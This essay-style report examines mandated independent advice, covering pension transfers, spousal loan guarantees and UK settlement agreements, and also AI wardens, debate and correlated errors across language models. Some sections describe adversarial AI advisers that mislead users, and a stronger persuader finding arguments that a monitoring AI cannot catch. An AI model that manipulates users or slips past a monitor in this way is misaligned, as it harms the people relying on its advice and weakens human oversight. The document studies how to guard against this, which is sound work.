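Whether a warden is worth having depends on how many advisers are adversarial. Suppose 1,000 people each talk to an AI adviser, and 100 of the advisers are adversarial. Based on the figures from the human experiment, a warden would prevent 35 bad decisions but spoil about 77 good ones. If 200 of the advisers were adversarial, it would prevent 70 bad decisions and spoil 69 good ones.

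If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the warden therefore breaks even when about 20 per cent of advisers are adversarial. More generally, let *p* be the share of adversarial advisers and *c* the cost of being misled, divided by the cost of missing good advice. The warden does more good than harm if

35.0 × *p* × *c* > 8.6 × (1 − *p*).

With *c* = 1, this gives *p* > 8.6 / 43.6, or about 20 per cent. The same calculation with the simulation results gives a much less favourable answer.

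| Cost of being misled, compared with missing good advice | Break-even share, human experiment | Break-even share, simulations |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20% | 40% |
| 5 times as high | 5% | 12% |
| 25 times as high | 1% | 3% |

When someone is deciding whether to pledge their home, being misled could easily cost 25 times as much as missing a good deal, so a warden might be worthwhile even if very few advisers were adversarial. The case is weaker for everyday purchases. Nearly half of the advice on the British Steel transfers was unsuitable, so they would have passed the test at any of these cost ratios, but a warden would still have had to recognise the bad advice.

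The human figures are rough. The 8.6-point loss comes from 120 participants and about 240 conversations with honest advisers, so chance could have moved it by several points. If the true loss were 15 points, the break-even share would be 30 per cent with both kinds of error weighted equally.

The calculation also assumes that people heed the warden equally no matter what share of its warnings are false. Half of the advisers in the experiment were adversarial, so a warning had a good chance of being right. In the simulations, the warden issued a little over twice as many high-risk warnings about adversarial advisers as about honest ones. If only one adviser in 100 were adversarial, and the warden flagged adversarial advisers at twice the rate of honest ones, about 49 of every 50 such warnings would concern an honest adviser, and many users would soon stop reading them.

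### Hearing from both sides

A warden comments on a persuader's arguments but does not have to argue for the other choice. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The hope is that it will be harder for a debater to keep up a lie than for its opponent to expose it.

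Researchers usually compare debate with AI consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer the researchers assigned it, whether or not that answer is correct. The judge can ask questions but hears no opposing argument. A person talking to one persuasive AI is in much the same position as the judge.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate and consultancy on claims about Covid-19. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Each session had three rounds, and the AI systems could cite reference sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

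The average change under consultancy was small because large effects in opposite directions largely offset each other. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 75 per cent of the time when the consultant argued for it. But when the consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, the judge gave it up in 51 per cent of sessions. The same persuasive AI could thus correct or mislead people, depending on which side it had to argue.

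Debate reduced this damage most among judges with mainstream views. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of consultancies. For sceptical judges, the advantage of debate was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, argue about scientific developments that most people know little about. Human judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, but did not improve after consultancy (51.3 to 48.8 per cent).

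This is weaker evidence for debate than it appears. The judges in the debate group began below 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. Each procedure had only about 100 participants, and the nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. Even after hearing both sides, 42 per cent of the judges in the debate group chose the wrong answer.

AI judges gave mixed results. When Carro and colleagues gave them no prior belief, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Rahman and colleagues had found AI judges more promising. Theirs beat the human judges, reaching 78.5 per cent, when told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. Someone too busy to follow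 a debate about her pension might ask her own AI to judge it, but this evidence suggests the result would depend heavily on which AI she used.

Debaters also need the relevant facts. An AI debater that had seen only the loan documents could not tell a wife that her husband's business was failing. These experiments also concerned statements that are either true or false, whereas a decision to marry, borrow or have surgery depends partly on what the person values. Two debaters could help the wife estimate her chance of losing the house, but she would still have to decide whether the business was worth that risk. If she was signing because she feared her husband, neither debater's arguments would make it safer for her to refuse.

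### Several advisers at once

Adding a second opinion can make people trust good advice less. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI's prediction. Those who also saw a second opinion every time followed the AI's mistakes less often, but they rejected more of its correct answers too, and their overall accuracy did not significantly change. It made little difference whether the researchers said the second opinion came from a person or another AI.

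In a further experiment, participants could choose whether to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once were less likely to follow the AI's mistakes and no more likely to reject its correct answers, though only when the second opinion agreed with the AI fairly often. This is some evidence against making second opinions compulsory. But the task involved film reviews, and nobody was trying to sell the participants anything. Someone already convinced by a skilled persuader may see no reason to ask for a second opinion.

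Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied panels of one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time. Each of the 348 participants predicted whether someone had a high income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. Three advisers produced more accurate decisions than one in the income and dating tasks, with accuracy on income rising from about 71 to 74 per cent. Five advisers brought no further benefit.

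Agreement among the advisers strongly influenced participants, even when the advisers were wrong. In the income task with three advisers, participants whose first answer was right kept it only 21 per cent of the time when all three contradicted them, but 60 per cent of the time when one agreed with them. A second AI that disagrees with the persuader could therefore help a person keep a sound judgement, but if it shares the persuader's errors, its agreement could make the person abandon that judgement.

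Letting judges confer did not reliably help. Carro and colleagues put AI judges into panels to discuss debates they had read. When all three members of a panel were copies of the same model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26 per cent of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18 per cent of the time. Panels of seven judges from a mix of models did improve through discussion. For human judges, combining separate votes after a debate raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, but discussion after the debate added nothing.

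### A warning label instead

A short warning would be much cheaper than a second AI. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested such a warning on 2,144 Americans who held economic views that most economists reject, such as the belief that rent control makes housing more affordable. Some participants first read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed and suggesting that its company's chief executive did too. ChatGPT then tried to change every participant's mind in three rounds of conversation.

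The warning reduced persuasion by 28 per cent. Participants moved 0.86 points on a five-point scale after reading it, compared with 1.20 points without it. They stayed interested in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more.

A warden reduced the adversary's success by more than half, but the two results are not directly comparable because one study measured opinions and the other measured choices. More importantly, DiGiuseppe and Robison had told ChatGPT to be truthful and to argue for the view that most economists hold, so their warning made people less likely to accept a correction. It might also make people less likely to be misled, but they did not test that.

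Someone who reads a general warning before the conversation cannot know which of the adviser's messages to distrust. Suppose the warning weakens good and bad advice equally, and both would otherwise be equally effective. If being misled is as harmful as rejecting good advice, the warning does more good than harm only when more than half of advisers are adversarial. If being misled is five times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent. The warden's thresholds in the human experiment were lower, at 20 and 5 per cent, because it responded to what the adviser wrote.

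Limiting how quickly an AI can write might be another cheap measure. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, holding the AI to human speed and length cut its effect by 4.2 points, or roughly 30 per cent, but the AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters. Such limits would also leave an honest AI less room to explain itself.

### Real stakes, long relationships and stronger persuaders

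No one in these experiments had to risk a home, a pension or a marriage. The largest sum was the £97 lottery prize, and the funds in the warden experiment were simulated. People might take more care when a mistake would ruin them. They might also be more frightened, and more grateful to an adviser that seemed to have an answer. A participant could ignore the adversarial AI without consequences, whereas Ms Thorne faced losing her home and her right to stay in Australia.

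The persuaders were also strangers. A person who has confided in the same AI for a year may trust it far more than a warden that appears when she is about to sign, and may take the warden's warning as an insult to a friend. She might react the same way to advice from a doctor or solicitor she knows.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied something a little closer to a lasting relationship. Participants discussed five questions about science, logic or probability with the same AI assistant. When the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation, an assistant with a record of good advice persuaded people 67 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for one with a record of bad advice. When they didn't reveal the answers, the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded people 48 per cent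 of the time, and the one that was always right did no better.

Most decisions with mandated advice give people little chance to learn this way. Someone transfers a pension once and may not find out for years whether the advice was good. She would have the same trouble judging a warden. If she ignores its warning and nothing bad happens for a while, the warning looks false. If she heeds it, she never sees how the deal would have turned out.

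The most important untested case is a persuader far stronger than today's. In the human warden experiment, the persuader was only one generation ahead of the warden, and both were models built for quick replies. A much stronger AI might find a misleading argument that neither the user nor the warden could see the flaw in. Debate would at least give it an equally strong opponent, but that opponent would have to explain the flaw in terms the user could follow. Researchers could begin to measure the problem by testing one warden against a series of stronger persuaders, each given time to practise against it.

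## What makes an adviser independent

In the warden experiment, Google had made both the AI that misled people and the AI that warned them. Whether that matters depends on what independence is supposed to prevent. There are four things an adviser can be independent of:

- **Money.** The adviser earns the same whether or not the person goes ahead.
- **Choice.** The stronger party does not pick or recommend the adviser.
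- **Instructions.** Nobody with a stake in the decision tells the adviser what to say.
- **Mistakes.** The adviser would not make the same errors as whoever gave the first recommendation.

An adviser can be independent in one way but not in another. A German abortion counsellor has no financial interest in abortions but must encourage the woman to continue the pregnancy. Two surgeons who have never met can still both misread the same scan.

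| Case | Money | Choice of adviser | Instructions | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension transfers (UK) | Same fee either way since 2020, with hardship exceptions | No rule in section 48 | Must presume that the client should stay | Trustees do not read the advice |
| Guarantees (England) | Solicitor may also act for the husband or the bank | Wife names the solicitor, who may be her husband's | Must think only of her interests | Relies on the bank's figures |
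| Prenuptial agreements (Australia) | Lawyer must be independent | No requirement | Must cover advantages and disadvantages | No requirement |
| Reverse mortgages (US) | No payment from the lender or from sellers of related products | Lender must give a list of agencies and may not steer | Must discuss alternatives and costs | No requirement |
| Spinal surgery (São Paulo hospital) | Reviewers gain nothing from what they recommend | Hospital runs the review and picks surgeons at random | Free to recommend against surgery | First reviewers come from another specialty |
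| Assisted dying (Netherlands) | No financial or organisational tie to the first doctor | First doctor calls a consultant, preferably from a roster | Must judge four legal conditions | Must see the patient in person |
| Abortion counselling (Germany) | Centre may have no financial interest in abortions | States must offer a choice of centres | Must encourage continuing the pregnancy | No requirement |
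| Second AI (warden experiment) | One company made both models | Researchers chose it | Told to look for manipulation | Read the same conversation, with no evidence of its own |

Most of these rules deal with money or employment, though English guarantee law does so loosely. They are less strict about referrals. American reverse-mortgage lenders may not steer customers to a counsellor, but the Dutch roster is only a preference. Hardly any of the rules address shared mistakes, and the São Paulo programme, which does the most to address them, is a hospital policy, not a law.

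Lawmakers understandably concentrate on money, because financial ties are easier to detect than other threats to independence. A regulator can find a commission in a contract, but a referral may be made by phone and leave no record. A mistake that two advisers share can be found only by checking both opinions against the facts.

The ban on contingent charging removes the adviser's success fee but can still leave the adviser dependent on whoever sends the clients. Suppose a pension adviser charges £3,000 whatever the recommendation, and one introducer supplies 50 clients a year. The introducer earns money only when a client transfers their pension. If the adviser tells most of them to stay, the introducer can send next year's clients, worth £150,000 in fees, to another adviser.

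Telling the client about a conflict of interest is a poor substitute for removing it. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which disclosure could reduce people's trust in the advice yet increase the pressure to follow it. People could feel obliged to help the adviser once they knew what the adviser stood to gain.

### When advisers expect a second opinion

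*Conflicted advice and second opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2015) found that advisers can become less careful when they know a client can get a second opinion, contrary to the sentinel effect.

Their first experiment had 146 advisers, each with a client who had to estimate how many of 900 dots were filled in. The client saw only nine of the dots and won a $5 voucher for an answer within ten of the truth. The adviser knew the answer was 301 but earned $5 if the client overestimated, or $10 if the client overestimated by 100 or more. Some clients also heard from a second adviser, who could study the whole grid but did not know the exact number and earned money only if the client was accurate.

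Advisers who knew their client had a second adviser exaggerated the number of dots by 173 on average, compared with 105 among advisers whose client had no second adviser or who did not know of one. About 79 per cent of those who knew overstated the number by at least ten, compared with 51 per cent of the others. They also said they cared more about their own payoff. Sah and Loewenstein think that a second opinion gives advisers an excuse to exaggerate, because the client is no longer relying on them alone.

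A later experiment found that advisers exaggerated least when the second opinion was likely to carry the most weight. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that advisers exaggerate to make up for clients averaging the two opinions. When clients could buy an exact answer from an unconflicted expert for 50 cents, the first adviser exaggerated by 70 dots. When the same expert charged $3, the first adviser exaggerated by 115. If the second adviser had seen the grid for only ten seconds, the exaggeration was 142 dots at the low price and 157 at the high one. This experiment had no group without a second adviser, but advisers working alone in the two earlier experiments had exaggerated by 120 and 112 dots. A good, cheap second opinion therefore probably made the first adviser more honest, and a bad one probably made the adviser less honest.

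Advisers also exaggerated less when the client might bring them future business. In a final experiment with 632 advisers and smaller rewards for exaggeration, those who expected a single round exaggerated by 70 dots if there was a second adviser and by 46 if there was not. Those who thought the client might come back for more advice or go elsewhere exaggerated by 31 dots with a second adviser and 37 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

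The sentinel effect should dominate when the reviewer can see what the first adviser saw, the client is certain to get the review, and the first adviser has something to lose. An obstetrician in the Latin American caesarean trial had to justify the operation to another doctor, and a Chicago mortgage broker knew that the counsellor would ask for proof of income. A salesman is more like the adviser in the first experiment if he meets a customer once and knows that her solicitor will have only an hour to get through a stack of forms. He can tell himself that the solicitor will deal with any problems.

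Even so, clients usually did better with a second opinion, because the unbiased advice helped them more than the extra exaggeration hurt. In the first experiment, 48 per cent of those with two advisers got the answer right, compared with 29 per cent of those with one.

Clients may be worst off when a second opinion is available but they don't get it. In another of the experiments, clients could get a second opinion only by paying $2. Their advisers exaggerated by 173 dots, about as much as when every client got a second opinion free (183) and far more than when there was none (112). Of these clients, 71 per cent paid. Those who trusted the first adviser were less likely to pay, although the advice they had received was no better. This is a good reason to make a second opinion compulsory where it is worth having.

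### Second opinions from people who sell the treatment

The second adviser in those experiments had nothing to sell. In many markets, the person giving the second opinion also hopes to do the work. Six of the American Medicaid programmes, for example, allowed the second surgeon to perform the operation.

In *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016) set up a laboratory market in which experts both diagnosed a problem and sold the treatment. Letting customers pay for a second opinion significantly reduced overtreatment, meaning treatment more expensive than the customer needed. When second opinions became cheaper, customers bought more of them, but overtreatment fell no further. The savings on treatment exceeded what customers spent on searching only at the lower price.

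Field experiments have been less encouraging. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 28 per cent recommended some. On some visits the patient mentioned uploading an X-ray to a free advice website and still waiting for a reply. *On the value of second opinions* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2021) reports that this reduced unnecessary recommendations only slightly, and that the difference could have been due to chance.

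Bindra and colleagues then ran a similar test with computers, in which undercover customers took machines with faulty memory to 103 German repair shops. Some customers said only that the computer did not start. Others added that they wanted a second opinion after another shop had found a hardware problem or called the fault irreparable.

| What the customer mentioned | Repaired | Average price |
|---|---|---|
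| No earlier opinion | 76% | €189 |
| A hardware problem | 68% | €212 |
| An irreparable hardware problem | 79% | €242 |

The differences in repair rates were not significant, but customers who mentioned an earlier opinion paid about 20 per cent more. The shops may have guessed that someone on a second visit would accept whatever they proposed, or that a customer who repeated a wrong diagnosis knew little about computers. The price comparison covered only 75 successful repairs, so the exact increase is uncertain.

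The laboratory and repair-shop results may be consistent. A first seller may avoid overselling because the customer might go elsewhere, while a second seller may be less restrained because they think the customer has finished searching. Mandated advice avoids this second problem if the adviser is barred from selling the service, as the first reviewers in São Paulo were.

### When both advisers are wrong

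Baumann and Rasch (2024) point out in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets* that an inappropriate recommendation may result from an inaccurate diagnosis instead of fraud. In such cases, a second honest adviser helps only if they don't make the same mistake.

Suppose two advisers each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of cases. If they tend to go wrong on the same cases, the figure is higher. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both advisers always fail together. For two advisers with the same error rate *p* and an error correlation *r*, the chance that both are wrong is

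*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

| Error correlation | Both advisers wrong | Share of the first adviser's errors that the second catches | Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 80% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 64% | 10% |
| 0.56 | 13.0% | 35% | 15% |
| 0.77 | 16.3% | 18% | 18% |

At a correlation of 0.77, a client learns very little when a second adviser agrees with the first. Her risk of a wrong answer falls only from 20 per cent to about 18 per cent. She will probably feel much surer than that, because two people with no connection have told her the same thing.

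Human advisers can lose independence by relying on the same information as someone else. Under the assisted dying bill for England and Wales, both doctors could have relied on one specialist's prognosis. An English solicitor advising a wife about her husband's loan works from the bank's figures, some of which came from his application. If he lied on it, the solicitor may mislead her even while explaining the loan correctly.

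### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models from companies including Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

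Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about two percentage points on the first set of questions. Accuracy mattered more, with pairs of more accurate models sharing more of their errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. These percentages cannot go straight into the table above because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

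Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro calculated each model's error on each question by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the model's probability. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77.

That measure makes forecasters look more alike than they are. Two people who know nothing and always answer "50 per cent" will both be 50 points too low whenever the event happens and 50 points too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors correlate perfectly even though neither has influenced the other. The last row of the table therefore illustrates what a correlation of 0.77 would mean for yes-or-no advice, not how often these three models are wrong together. The comparison with people is still suggestive, because Spiro gives a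 typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and the measure should inflate their correlations too.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer AI models and did score their answers as right or wrong, as the table assumes. The models judged which of two responses to a prompt was better. On 400 pairs of responses, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91 to 93 per cent of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68). At that accuracy, this correlation means that when one model errs, another makes the same error about 60 per cent of the time. On a second set of 300 pairs, the three were right only 71 per cent of the time, and the correlation was 0.60.

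Using models from different developers did not help much here either. Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. The correlation fell to 0.07 for a leading model paired with a small open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run.

The small model would still be a worse second adviser, because the small models were wrong about a third of the time. Suppose the first AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 80 wrong. With the correlations above, a second leading model would catch about 32 of those errors and wrongly dispute 32 correct answers. A small model would catch about 44 errors but wrongly dispute around 300 correct answers, so many that hardly anyone would keep listening to it.

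Polling many models has a similar limit, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for Gemini alone. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a client would not have known which answer to trust.

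### What independence would require of an AI adviser

Using another developer's model is the obvious precaution, and it makes most sense as a way to keep the seller's financial interests and instructions from shaping the advice. A company that sells investments through its own AI has a reason to make a second AI lenient, and a competitor may not. The test results give much less support for expecting a competitor's model to supply information the first one lacks.

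Who pays for an AI adviser needs as much attention as a pension adviser's fee. If the AI's owner received a commission on completed sales, that would be a form of contingent charging. A subscription paid by the user would avoid this, as would a levy on sellers that does not depend on what users decide. But the seller could still influence which adviser customers use by offering one AI as the default and leaving them to find the others.

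Independence of instructions is harder to check from outside because users normally can't see the instructions that developers and businesses write for an AI. Two assistants with different names might be following the same instruction about how to describe a fee. A regulator could require the second AI's instructions to be public, or bar the seller from writing any part of them.

Different evidence would probably reduce shared mistakes more than a different model would. Some of the hardest questions about Colombian law concerned a government resolution the models had not been given, or a court ruling issued after their training. Supplying the missing document might have helped with those questions, but adding a sixteenth model would not have. Similarly, a second AI checking a guarantee would need the company's accounts, not just the husband's summary, and they would have to come from someone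 other than him.

A second adviser's independence also depends on whether they have already heard the first one's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two procedures using more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. In one, a person saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the other, a person and the AI answered separately, and a second person settled any disagreement. The second procedure produced the right answer 4.45 percentage points more often. But when the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time. People and AI systems evidently find some of the same cases hard, so a human adviser does not guarantee independence from an AI's mistakes.

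These results count against relying on a related model for a second answer. They count less against using one to watch for manipulation, because a model may need only the conversation to notice that a salesman has invented a deadline or gets angrier each time the customer hesitates. Judging whether a fund is a bad investment requires knowing its returns and fees. This difference fits the warden experiment, in which a weaker model from the same developer more than halved the dishonest adviser's success.

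A less accurate model can sometimes be right about facts that a more accurate one gets wrong. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4 on questions where they disagreed and one of them was right. Gemini was right more often on every set of questions, but GPT-5.4 was still right in a fair number of cases.

The argument for a related warden is weakest when nothing in the conversation looks like pressure. A persuader can state a false figure calmly, and a warden that shares the mistaken belief won't correct it. If the persuader claims that a fund has beaten the market for ten years, the customer would be better served by having the warden look up the fund's published results than by asking a third AI whether the claim sounds right.

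## Whom the requirement protects

Even a fully independent adviser can do more for the stronger party than for the client. When a wife guarantees her husband's debts, proper legal advice should reduce the risk that he has unduly influenced her. According to *Undue influence* (2012), New Law Journal's digest of a Court of Appeal judgment, it should reduce "even more" the risk that a court will treat the bank as having known about the influence.

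In *Judgment*, an imagined dissent in the *Etridge* case, the legal scholar Rosemary Auchmuty (2010) charges that before the House of Lords tightened the rules in 2001, lenders had made solicitors wholly responsible for ensuring that a wife consented freely, and did not have to care how good the advice was. The tighter rules improved the advice but left that responsibility with the solicitors.

### How a certificate moves the risk

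1. The law makes a deal unsafe for the stronger party. A court may refuse to enforce a guarantee if the husband pressured his wife into it, and an employee's promise not to sue her employer is normally void.
2. The stronger party can remove most of that danger by having the person see an adviser, who signs a statement that the advice was given.
3. If the person later objects, the stronger party produces the statement. It can usually rely on it without showing what the adviser actually said.
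4. The person can still sue the adviser for negligence. If she wins, the adviser or the adviser's insurer pays, and the deal stands.

The claim against the adviser may be worth very little. Auchmuty recounts that the solicitor in Mrs Etridge's case told the bank he had explained the charge over her £505,000 house, though he had explained nothing. His firm admitted failing in its duty, but the trial judge awarded her only £2 because he decided that she would have signed even after a full explanation.

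### Signing away employment claims

In a UK settlement agreement, an employer pays an employee to end a dispute, and in return she gives up claims such as unfair dismissal. Section 203 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* makes any such waiver void by default. Otherwise, as Lord Justice Mummery (2005) explained in *Hinton v University of East London*, employers could have new recruits sign away all their statutory rights.

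A settlement agreement escapes this rule if it meets several conditions:

- It is in writing and relates to the particular proceedings.
- The employee has received advice from a "relevant independent adviser" on its terms and effect, especially on whether she can still go to an employment tribunal.
- The adviser has insurance, or a professional indemnity, against a claim by the employee for losses the advice causes.
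- The agreement names the adviser and states that the conditions are met.

The adviser can be a lawyer, or a trade union official or advice-centre worker whose organisation has certified them as competent. The adviser cannot work for the employer or act for it in the matter, but section 203 does not stop the employer from recommending the adviser or paying the bill. The insurance condition shows that Parliament expected some of the advice to be bad and arranged for someone other than the employer to pay for the resulting losses.

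The advice can also be narrow. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *Legal fees for advising on settlement agreements*, it does not have to cover whether the offer is a good one, which may be what the employee most needs to know. The Association of Costs Lawyers' *Tribunal wrongly substituted own view of claimants decisions in making costs order* describes how a university offered its employee Mrs Solomon £50,000 to settle, plus £500 for advice on the offer. She refused and won only £1,900, and the tribunal ordered her to pay £20,000 towards the university's costs.

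The Employment Appeal Tribunal sent the costs order back for a fresh hearing. It thought £500 would buy advice only on the terms and effect of the agreement, and that the sum was "wholly unrealistic" if it was meant to cover advice on the merits of settling. A lawyer with time to read Mrs Solomon's case might have told her to take the £50,000. Narrow advice can therefore hurt an employee who turns down a good offer as well as one who accepts a bad one.

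The best evidence on cost comes from the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which surveyed 150 law firms and visited 25 for its *Thematic Review* (2023) of non-disclosure agreements, the confidentiality terms often included in settlements. It found that employers who contributed to the employee's legal costs usually offered £250 to £750, enough for little more than signing off the agreement. They typically gave the employee seven days to sign, and one agreement was drafted and finished in a day. Employees' solicitors rarely changed the terms, and their files contained little evidence of clear advice about confidentiality.

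The way employers pay for advice can make this worse. The usual £500 is payable only if the employee settles, according to Employment Law Worldview's *When is refusing a settlement offer the reasonable conduct of ET proceedings*. A solicitor whose client cannot pay therefore earns nothing if the client refuses, which amounts to contingent charging. Browne Jacobson notes that official guidance from October 2019 asks employers to pay whether or not the employee signs. The SRA also thought that sending employees to preferred firms risked favouring employers, according to Legal Futures' *SRA*. Reforms to non-disclosure agreements take effect in January 2027, according to Jones (2026), in *Young women should not meet adults alone at work, says Phillipson*.

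An employer can also avoid the advice requirement. If a conciliator from Acas, the public service for workplace disputes, helps the two sides agree, the settlement binds the employee even if she has not consulted a lawyer.

### Mrs Padden and her solicitors

Lord Justice McCombe (2013), in *Padden v Bevan Ashford (A Firm)*, describes a client whose solicitors let her down. In March 2003 Heather Padden, a teacher in Devon, learned that her husband, a financial adviser, had stolen from his clients. He had taken about £2 million in all, including £800,000 from a Mrs Partridge. Her husband's solicitor told Mrs Padden that he would go to prison unless the family sold their home and repaid Mrs Partridge. He said she would have to see a solicitor of her own but should ignore any advice not to sign.

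Three days later she walked into a local office of the law firm Bevan Ashford without an appointment. A recently qualified solicitor told her that she was taking a huge risk and advised her not to sign anything.

On 10 April Mrs Padden went to the firm's Exeter office to sign a charge over the house and three other documents. The solicitor there, Mr Mackay, told her she could talk to someone if she wanted to. Her husband answered for her that she already had, and Mr Mackay asked nothing more. He then certified that a solicitor or legal executive had explained the charge to her and that, to the best of his knowledge, she was signing freely and without undue influence. A week later, after his firm had received a letter from other solicitors about the court order freezing her husband's assets, he wrote to her, "Obviously, I know nothing about this at all".

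Mrs Padden's husband still received a six-year sentence. Mrs Partridge sued the couple, and Mrs Padden's lawyers at the time thought she had no real defence. Mrs Partridge, the creditor, was hardly a stronger party, since she was herself a victim of theft. Cancelling the charge would have moved the loss from Mrs Padden to Mrs Partridge, though both had been wronged, whereas a claim against the solicitors put some of it on the firm that had failed to do its job.

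The first judge dismissed Mrs Padden's claim against the firm after hearing only her evidence. He thought it an "absurdity" to impose a duty of full advice on a solicitor who had agreed to see someone off the street, but in 2011 the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial. According to WLR Daily's summary of *Padden v Bevan Ashford (a firm)* (2012), a solicitor who signs such a certificate must have advised the client or taken steps to check that someone else had advised her properly, and telling her not to sign is not enough. Mrs Padden needed to hear that her husband would almost certainly face prosecution whatever she did.

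At the retrial the judge accepted that she would not have signed if she had known this. He awarded her £67,037 plus interest, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award in July 2013, more than ten years after she signed.

The system works worst for the people whom the law of undue influence most needs to protect. Both firms had failed in their duty, but Mrs Padden received £67,037 and Mrs Etridge £2, because a client must show that good advice would have changed her decision. Mrs Padden could show this because she had signed to secure a benefit that hardly existed. A woman who signs because her husband threatens her may know exactly what she is risking, and would have signed even after excellent advice. She therefore has little or no claim against a careless solicitor, whose certificate may also defeat her defence against the bank.

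A client who sues her solicitor also has to prove what the solicitor said at a meeting years earlier. Mr Mackay could not remember his meeting with Mrs Padden, and the judge believed her account. Mrs Kenyon-Brown, who was suing her solicitors in one of the *Etridge* appeals, lost because she could give no reliable evidence of what they had left out.

### What pension trustees gain

An adviser's statement protects pension trustees from a civil penalty and gives them an answer if a former member complains. It does less for them than a solicitor's statement does for a bank, because a transfer is valid even if the trustees don't check for advice, so they don't need the statement to make it enforceable.

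The scheme and the employer gain more from the transfer itself. Once the trustees have paid a member £350,000, the scheme no longer owes her £14,000 a year for life, and the employer no longer bears the risk that she will live to 100. Some employers have valued this enough to pay members extra to leave. When the British Steel transfers went wrong, former members sought redress from the advisers and the compensation scheme, not from the pension scheme. An insistent client is in an even weaker position, because the adviser has a record that she rejected the advice.

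### Why the weaker party may want the deal to be binding

The best defence of these rules is that the weaker party often needs to be able to make a binding promise. Suppose an employee has an even chance of winning £20,000 at a tribunal, and each side would spend £4,000 on the case. On average she would end up with £6,000 and the employer would lose £14,000. A settlement of £10,000 would leave each £4,000 better off. But if she could take the money and sue anyway, the employer would have no reason to offer it. Lord Justice Mummery gave this as the reason for the exception in section 203.

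The same argument applies to loans and marriages. If a wife could always escape her guarantee, banks would stop accepting guarantees from wives, including those who understand the risk and want the business to have the money. Someone with children from an earlier marriage might not remarry if no agreement could protect the children's inheritance.

Auchmuty is sceptical about the threat to lending. She points out that banks threaten to restrict credit whenever anyone suggests that they lend more responsibly, but have never carried out the threat. In 1980 the House of Lords made lenders find out whether a wife had her own interest in the home. Solicitors complained about the work and expense, then adapted. This is good evidence that lenders can adapt to stricter duties, but weaker evidence about what would happen if they had no safe route at all, because English courts have never tried that.

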